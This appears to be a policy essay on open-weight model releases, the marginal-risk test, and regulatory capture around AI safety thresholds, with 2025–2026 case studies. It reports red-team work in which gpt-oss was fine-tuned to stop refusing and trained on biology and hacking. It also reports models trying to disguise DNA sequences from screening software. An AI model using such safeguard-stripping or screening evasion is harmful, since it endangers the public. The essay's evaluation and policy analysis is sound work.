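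## Open-weight releases: comparing a model with what is already available

Anthropic could retrain the filters on Claude Fable 5, and the US government could force the company to take the model offline within hours, because Fable 5 ran on servers that somebody controlled. Neither is possible with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The critics' objection is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a threshold that would only add filters to a hosted model blocks the release of an open-weight one. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but OpenAI gained little from this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company roughly halved several sets of biological training data. The model still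 did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount.

A ban also prevents more beneficial uses than a filter does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes the benefits of open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. People outside a few companies can decide what a model should and shouldn't do, and smaller firms can compete by adapting it. But some research also needs the training data, which developers often keep private.

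People can keep using published weights for years, so a ban would deprive them of a lot, but this is also a reason for caution. Suppose a model turns out to be dangerous and its developer notices after three months. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it. If the weights are public, attackers can keep using them until newer models or better defences make them irrelevant. If that takes four years, attackers have the model for 16 times as long. A developer can also host a model first and publish the weights later, but it can't do the reverse. So even a developer who thinks its model is probably safe has some reason to wait before publishing the weights.

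### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues offered a constructive alternative to fixed thresholds. They proposed to judge an open-weight model by how much risk it adds to what already exists, in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
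4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies a six-step test of added risk to two threats. It rates the added risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. It rates the added risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and defences were weak. The paper also checks seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and finds six incomplete, though it notes that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger.

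In the rule for weighing restrictions, p × r × L > C, this comparison mostly concerns r, the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent. If r is close to zero because an equally capable model is already public, people can judge the restriction without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is or how much harm it would do, which are the estimates experts disagree about most.

These conclusions can become outdated, though. The low rating for software flaws depended on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In autumn 2026 the UK's cyber agency reported attackers using "cheap, capable open models". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm a model may do later, because users retrain it. It proposes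 triggers for a new evaluation. A new evaluation can warn defenders, but developers cannot recall weights they have already released.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that their test is not a complete method for deciding on releases. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers that somebody has thought of.

### OpenAI retrains gpt-oss to do harm

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further on biology problems, letting it use a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges.

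The retrained biology model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. On outside tests from SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. The hacking training barely helped, and on simulated networks every version of gpt-oss failed every time unless it got hints.

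Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens their conclusion. But gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on one new test, even without the extra training. Biologists had written that test from procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online, with errors in the hands-on steps. Of the internal tests, it was arguably the closest to practical laboratory skill, so averaging results across tests may hide the most relevant difference.

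The comparison with o3 also assumes that attackers can already get past o3's safeguards. OpenAI hosts o3 and can monitor or withdraw it, so an open-weight model that matches it adds little risk only if that assumption holds. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed models are safe. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what a successful attacker might get.

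### Meta compares Code World Model with older rivals

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a simpler comparison, in which Meta ran its 32-billion-parameter coding model and three competing open models through the same biology, chemistry and hacking tests. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four took over any of the ten practice machines. Meta rated the risk as "moderate" and released the weights.

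The report is dated May 2026, but all three models used for comparison date from 2025. Comparing Code World Model with open models from 2026, if they were stronger, would only have made it look less dangerous.

A more serious gap is that Meta did no malicious retraining, reasoning that a malicious user would probably not be an expert in developing language models. But a user without that expertise can use a model that someone else has retrained and shared. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. Meta acknowledged that retraining was worth testing and said it planned to do so. It also listed limits on construct validity, including that it had not tested the model on a realistic company network with defenders.

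### Reflection compares Beam with Kimi K3

Reflection, an American developer, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that it did not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open models. But Beam ranked first of 13 open models on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, scoring 61% compared with a human expert baseline of 31%. The top five models scored within one percentage point of each other, so Reflection had some reason to treat Beam as comparable to the other leading models.

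Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria that outside specialists had helped to write.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person with Kimi scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. The trial therefore can't show that Beam is safer than Kimi, and Reflection says the result is not statistically significant.

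Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help to novices. Unlike the Active Site trial, its trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly. The low scores are still some evidence for the conclusion, because people who score zero with a model can't have gained any points from it. But the sample was small. If nobody in a group of ten writes a good plan, the true rate among similar people could still be as high as 26%, using the same 95% bound as for quiet releases. Rare successes, such as the person who scored 56, matter more than averages when the worry is a rare attacker.

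Reflection also counted Beam's refusals in the model's favour. In one test, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk biology requests, the second-best result among the 13 models. This would be useful evidence for a hosted model, but it is weak evidence for an open-weight one, given how easily OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing.

### Comparing scores still relies on scores

All three companies based their decisions largely on hazard proxies, so comparing models still requires validation, but the developer has less to show. It only needs to know that a model scoring no higher than an available one gives attackers no more help, whereas a fixed threshold would require it to know which score is dangerous.

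Even this smaller claim lacks good evidence. Trials with people have not yet established that higher scores correspond to more uplift in the laboratory. Models with equal scores can also differ in ways the tests don't measure. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to retrain or run, and how often it hallucinates. Reflection advertises that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of many models in its class. That is good for ordinary users, but it would also let an attacker with a fixed budget make three to four times as many attempts, which a comparison of scores per question would not show.

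A critic who argues for releasing a model because its marginal risk is low can't also dismiss the tests entirely, because that argument assumes the tests can at least rank models. The exception is an argument that rests on something else, such as the same instructions being in public textbooks.

### Ten small steps

Another objection concerns what happens when every developer applies the test. Suppose that developers may publish any model that raises the risk by no more than 5% over what is already available. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of

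1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or about 63%, although no developer ever added more than 5%. Wallace and colleagues warned of this ratchet and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Something similar has already happened to the test scores. The table shows the accuracy of each company's model on three SecureBio tests, alongside that of the best rival open model in the company's comparison.

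| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | Best rival, Meta's comparison | Beam | Best rival, Reflection's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 21–22% | 23.8% | 40.7% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 31.2% | 48.1% | 61% | 60.7% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 32.7% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 59.3% |

Gpt-oss was the best rival on all three tests in Meta's comparison, so a model that OpenAI had released as a small addition to what was available became part of the next developer's baseline. Beam would have beaten every model in Meta's comparison, but by November its scores were similar to those of other models. The two companies used somewhat different sets of questions, and a higher score does not mean a proportional rise in risk. Still, the scores show how models can keep improving while each is rated "no material increase".

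Steps larger than 5% may also go unnoticed. Meta reported a margin of about eight points either way on gpt-oss's virology score of 40.7%. A new model that scored 48% would be hard to distinguish from gpt-oss, even though its score would be 18% higher. If the risk rose by 20% at each step instead of 5%, ten steps would multiply it by more than six.

Defenders of the marginal test reply that one developer's refusal doesn't stop the risk from rising. If one of the ten developers holds back and the other nine still add 5% each, the risk rises by 55% instead of 63%. If the others would have built equally strong models anyway, the refusal makes no difference. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. He cites an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that the leading ones were only four to seven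 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. This reply is persuasive for a single company, but not for a government or a group of companies that could restrain most of the field.

A second reply is that defences also improve. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk after ten releases is about 2% lower than at the start. Steps 3 and 5 of the marginal-risk test account for such improvements, but none of the three companies measured how fast defences were improving.

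The most direct solution is to use a fixed baseline. For example, a developer could compare every model with the best open model of January 2026 and allow a total increase of 25%. If each new model added 5% over the previous one, the first four would pass and the fifth would fail. But someone would have to justify the 25%, which brings back the unproven cut-off that the comparison was meant to avoid. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its model added no more than each of the previous four.

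### The dispute over limits in 2026

In July 2026, reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Most of the AI industry objected, and many companies did so in an open letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) replied that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that made open-weight models good. Much of their disagreement depends on who decides which capabilities are dangerous, and therefore on the tests used to identify them.

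A ban based on nationality would not use test results to estimate hazard, so doubts about the tests are no argument against it. The better objection is that it would treat an American and a Chinese model differently even if they had the same abilities. It would also prevent little misuse, since an attacker could ignore a rule about what American companies may use.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) instead proposes requiring safety tests for every model, wherever it came from. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed independent risk evaluations. Both proposals would restrict open weights less than a ban, but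 both would make releases depend more on the tests. Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, a test that has not been shown to predict harm could block a promised release.

Other writers doubted that governments could control open weights well. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own digital systems. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* also raised the implications for national sovereignty over AI. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls could still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

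American law may add a further limit. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway. By October the Trump administration had an unpublished framework for AI models. Conner (2026), in Lawfare, called it a de facto licensing system and pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This uncertainty is worse for open-weight developers, because a company that learns too late that it needed permission can switch off a hosted model but can't recall published weights.

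How much American limits would achieve depends partly on China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that President Xi Jinping called in July for more open source and for "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. If Beijing blocked future open-weight releases, people could keep using existing copies, but the argument that somebody else will publish the next model anyway would be much weaker.

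### Defending the later steps

A government that can't keep capable models out of attackers' hands can make the rest of an attack harder. Kapoor and colleagues suggested in 2024 that information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack and that interventions at later stages might be stronger. Their six-step test can also help identify the stages at which defences would work better.

One such defence is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. Because an attacker has to complete every stage, making one stage harder reduces the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If, to use invented figures, screening cut an attacker's chance of acquiring the material from 50% to 10%, the chance of a successful attack would fall by 80%, whichever model the attacker used. Withholding one of several equally capable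 open models would barely change that chance.

Screening is also easier to validate than a virology test, because inspectors can place test orders and count how many the supplier catches. But screening doesn't cover every route. If half of the successful attacks would have used material the attackers didn't need to order, the reduction in the example is only 40%.

Models may also learn to get around DNA screening. Reflection had 13 open models try to disguise DNA sequences from screening software. Kimi K3 averaged 46.2% and Beam 27.9%, although Beam's best attempt out of three averaged 51.6%. Other AI models marked the answers, the software was not the DNA suppliers' own, and nobody ordered any DNA, so these scores don't show that a real order would get through. Suppliers could still use the results to find and fix weaknesses, even if the scores don't predict attacks.

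DNA suppliers may need years to adopt better screening, but a developer can publish weights in a day. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, and they want more investment in making society resilient before then. Developers could help by letting defenders use a model before its weights are public. A software company could then fix the flaws the model finds, and a DNA supplier could update its screening, while the developer could still decide not to publish.

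## Regulatory capture: who gains from thresholds nobody can check?

A developer that lets defenders use a model before publishing its weights also decides when the model is safe enough to publish, usually by thresholds it set itself. Critics suspect that large companies will use this discretion against their rivals, and that laws based on the same thresholds will make this easier.

### How an uncheckable threshold creates discretion

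Suppose a hypothetical biology test is scored from 0 to 100, and nobody can show that any cut-off between 40 and 70 is wrong. A large company's model scores 50 and a smaller rival's open-weight model scores 60. If the company persuades a regulator to set the cut-off at 55, only the rival's model will be restricted. A cut-off of 45 would restrict both models and one of 65 would restrict neither, but the company could defend any of the three equally well. If research later showed that the cut-off had to lie between 40 and 45, the company could no longer defend one that exempted its own model.

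Without such research, influence goes to whoever supplies the tests, the data and the experts. Outside organisations wrote several of the common biology tests and built the cyber ranges, but large developers set most of the cut-offs, run most of the tests on their own models and choose what to publish. They or their industry body also helped run or pay for two of the largest trials with people.

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, above all to keep out competitors. A few firms each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they lobby hard for it, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it. Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules often have sincere supporters too. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales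 in parts of the American South, which Baptists wanted on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from because legal shops had to close. In AI, safety advocates could be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers, although a single company or executive might be both.

Developers seeking regulatory capture would support thresholds that burden their rivals more than themselves, want to keep control of the testing, and resist rules that let outsiders stop their releases. Developers who were sincerely worried would accept outside checks, and would accept some burdens even when competitors did not. Support for many rules fits both motives, because a large company can believe in a precaution and also afford it more easily than its rivals.

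### Who backed SB 1047

Some of the largest AI developers raised concerns about California's SB 1047, contrary to what the simple version of capture predicts. The bill's $100 million cost threshold spared nearly all start-ups. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta wrote to Senator Wiener about the bill, and that Meta said it could make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI said that the bill created legal uncertainty and that the federal government should regulate AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked the governor for a veto and called the requirements "premature" (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

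These companies behaved as if they expected the bill to burden them. They were acting in their own interest, but they weren't trying to use thresholds against smaller rivals. OpenAI's preference for federal rules could reflect a wish for one set of standards or a hope that Congress would take longer to act.

Anthropic's position changed as the bill did. It first wrote to say it would support the bill only if legislators amended it, though it considered a policy like its own a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division, identity checks on customers buying large amounts of cloud computing, and penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor an imminent risk. Legislators adopted many of the changes and rejected many others.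 On 21 August 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

The amendments are consistent with self-interest, since they removed an official body that could have told developers how to test and made fines less likely before anything went wrong. Anthropic's eventual support is more consistent with concern about safety, because it got only part of what it wanted and its larger rivals still opposed the bill. But Anthropic had already applied its own safety policy to two major product launches, so a similar legal duty would have burdened it less than a company without such a policy.

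Anthropic later backed stronger outside checks than OpenAI did. In 2026 it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A company trying to keep control of its own tests would be unlikely to endorse the stricter bill, even if it expected the testing to be harder for smaller rivals to afford.

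### The letter defending open weights

The same Axios article, published on 22 July 2026, reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Both mainly sell access to closed models, so restrictions on open weights would remove cheaper competitors. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that all three would gain if Washington blocked Chinese developers of open models.

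Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them. The two companies' signatures are some evidence against the idea that closed-model companies were acting together to shut out open weights. That evidence is weak because signing did not commit anyone to publish a model or oppose a particular law.

The supporters of open weights had interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. Reflection, the developer of Beam, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as did Cohere and Mistral, whose researchers had helped write the sceptical 2024 paper on AI and biology. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but opposed premature restrictions and favoured "protections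 tied to real and demonstrated harms". If lawmakers made demonstrated harm a condition for any restriction, they could not act on biological weapons until after an attack. That standard would suit companies that sell or build on open models, just as a low cut-off would suit companies that sell closed ones.

Anthropic's refusal is consistent with both regulatory capture and real concern about harm. In its statement on open weights, Anthropic asked for safety tests on "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", and said that testing should settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Even if every model faced the same test, failing it would usually hurt open-weight developers more, because they can't rely on filters. Anthropic would therefore gain from the rule even if its reasons for requesting it were sincere.

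### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how quickly models can help build their successors, and a way to pace the most advanced development. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block training as well as release. Amodei preferred capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because, under thresholds, a developer could move faster by making its models safer.

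David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The arithmetic supports him if the rules cover small companies. Suppose assessments and outside testing cost $20 million a year, an invented figure. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend half. But Amodei was writing about frontier developers, and a law could leave out most custom models. However, a capability threshold, unlike a computing threshold, can cover a small model that is good at something dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about such models too,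 especially ones that people can download and modify. Lawmakers would have to choose between exempting small developers and covering every dangerous model.

Sacks had been making the charge for at least a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called "perplexing". The Decoder connected the dispute to the company's support for SB 53. In March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to keep out competitors (MRC Free Speech America (2026)). This barely affects his argument about costs, since a start-up pays the same whatever Anthropic believes. Sacks's own neutrality is also in dispute. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, says he has ties to hundreds of companies whose finances were affected by his decisions in government.

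Some of Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic heavily. He wanted companies to stay liable for harm even if they followed the rules, and states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Anthropic also said it would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. But it voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days before a new model could help improve the next, while Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, so investors evidently didn't expect the plan to do the company much harm.

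The shorter voluntary wait fits either motive. A company that wanted to burden others would choose a shorter wait for itself, but a worried company would also hesitate to pause for three months while its competitors continued. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, is more sceptical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He added in a newsletter that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale.

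Capture also requires a willing government. President Trump rejected the first round of these calls in September, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks later. The federal government's most forceful restriction so far, the recall of Claude Fable 5, applied to Anthropic itself. Federal capture through capability thresholds is therefore still a prediction, because Congress has not passed the laws it would require.

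### The subscribers' lawsuit

Companies could also agree on restrictions without government involvement. On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and had thereby made subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the case centres on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs also cited a July statement by AI company employees about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

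The plaintiffs complained that rival companies had taken a "shortcut" by agreeing on collective restraint (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to a company slowing its own work or asking Congress for rules. The alleged wrong is closer to a cartel than to regulatory capture, because a cartel needs no help from regulators.

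Executives alarmed by the same events might say the same things, so their public agreement on one day is weak evidence of a deal. But slower progress could also save each of their companies money on training without the risk of falling behind. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, which a company trying to hide a cartel would be unlikely to do. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work did not need to wait for a waiver.

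An unproven threshold would make such cases harder to judge. Suppose four rivals agreed not to release any model that scored above 60 on a proxy measure of hazard until they had better safeguards. The agreement protects the public if a score of 60 marks a real increase in danger, but otherwise the companies have agreed to sell worse products. Their customers could not tell which was true, and a judge might not be able to either.

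### When developers restrict too little

A developer with discretion over a threshold can also use that discretion to clear its own model. Ho and Berg warned that companies have reason to test too gently. In the example with scores of 50 and 60, the large company could argue for a cut-off of 65 and release its model without safeguards. It could also keep a cut-off of 45 and spend less effort drawing out the model's abilities, so that the model scored 44. Outsiders would find the second method harder to detect.

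Anthropic's record is also mixed. It put safeguards on Claude Opus 4 although the model had scored below the company's own limit in the planning trial, which is the opposite of what the worry about regulatory capture predicts. But in October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would have overridden some state laws.

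A virology score seems unlikely to meet that standard, because existing tests can make a danger plausible but give almost no evidence of whether an attack is imminent. Weak validation would therefore have favoured release under the draft. Hashim (2026) thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and thought Anthropic's business interests were prevailing (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

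Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic then said it would revise the text (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November plan was stricter than the draft on both blocking and state laws. The draft is some of the best evidence that a large developer would shape rules to its advantage, but it would have done so by weakening restrictions, which would have helped many of its rivals too.

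### What a motive can show

Anyone can assess a published argument without knowing who paid for it. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law requiring them, but the alarms still warn people of fires. Similarly, Anthropic's profit from a threshold doesn't show that the threshold is in the wrong place, and Nvidia's profit from open weights doesn't show that they are dangerous.

A company's motives matter more when the public has to take its word. If a developer would call its cut-off well founded whether or not it was, its saying so is no evidence that it is. Anthropic never published the threat analysis behind its 2.8 limit for Opus 4, so outsiders had to trust the company on the part they most needed to check. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are better evidence. One example is Anthropic's admission that its biology results were ambiguous, which critics on both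 sides could use.

### Limiting discretion without outcome data

Regulators can reduce this reliance on trust without waiting for proof that a test predicts harm. For example, they can require developers to publish their marking rubrics, with dangerous details removed, and to show the full version to vetted reviewers. A developer then couldn't quietly mark its own model more leniently. Reviewers would also catch mistakes such as a cut-off that no model can reach, which Ho and Berg suspected in Anthropic's planning trial.

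Developers should also fix the cut-off and the rule for combining several results before testing. In the earlier example, the large company could choose 55 because it knew both scores. If it had to choose the cut-off before testing, it would risk restricting its own model and sparing the rival's. It might still guess the scores from older models, so an outside body should choose some of the questions and keep them secret until the test.

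*Outside evaluators* can run the tests instead of the developer, but their independence depends on who hires them. Anthropic's draft bill let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to please the client. A regulator could remove that reason by charging every developer a fee and assigning the evaluators itself. Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, Amodei's comparison, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

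A right of appeal would force whoever restricts a model to give reasons that a second body could examine. Anthropic had no such process when officials gave it 90 minutes to take Fable 5 offline. In an emergency, the restriction could take effect at once, with a hearing within days. Outsiders should also be able to appeal against a decision to release a model, because a process open only to developers will correct only the decisions that are too strict.

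A restriction with an *expiry date* lapses after, say, a year unless the regulator renews it with up-to-date evidence. A company that benefits from an old threshold then can't rely on everyone forgetting about it. Expiry works well for filters on a hosted model, because the developer can switch them back on. A release of open weights can't be reversed, so the regulator should have to explicitly approve it first, in case a restriction lapses only because the regulator lacked the staff to renew it on time.

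*Size exemptions* address Sacks's complaint about fixed costs. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above a revenue threshold, so large companies can't use them to drain small ones. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, and an exempt company could publish a dangerous model. The government could instead apply those duties to small developers too and pay for their tests. If testing cost $2 million per model, an invented figure, testing 20 models a year would cost $40 million.
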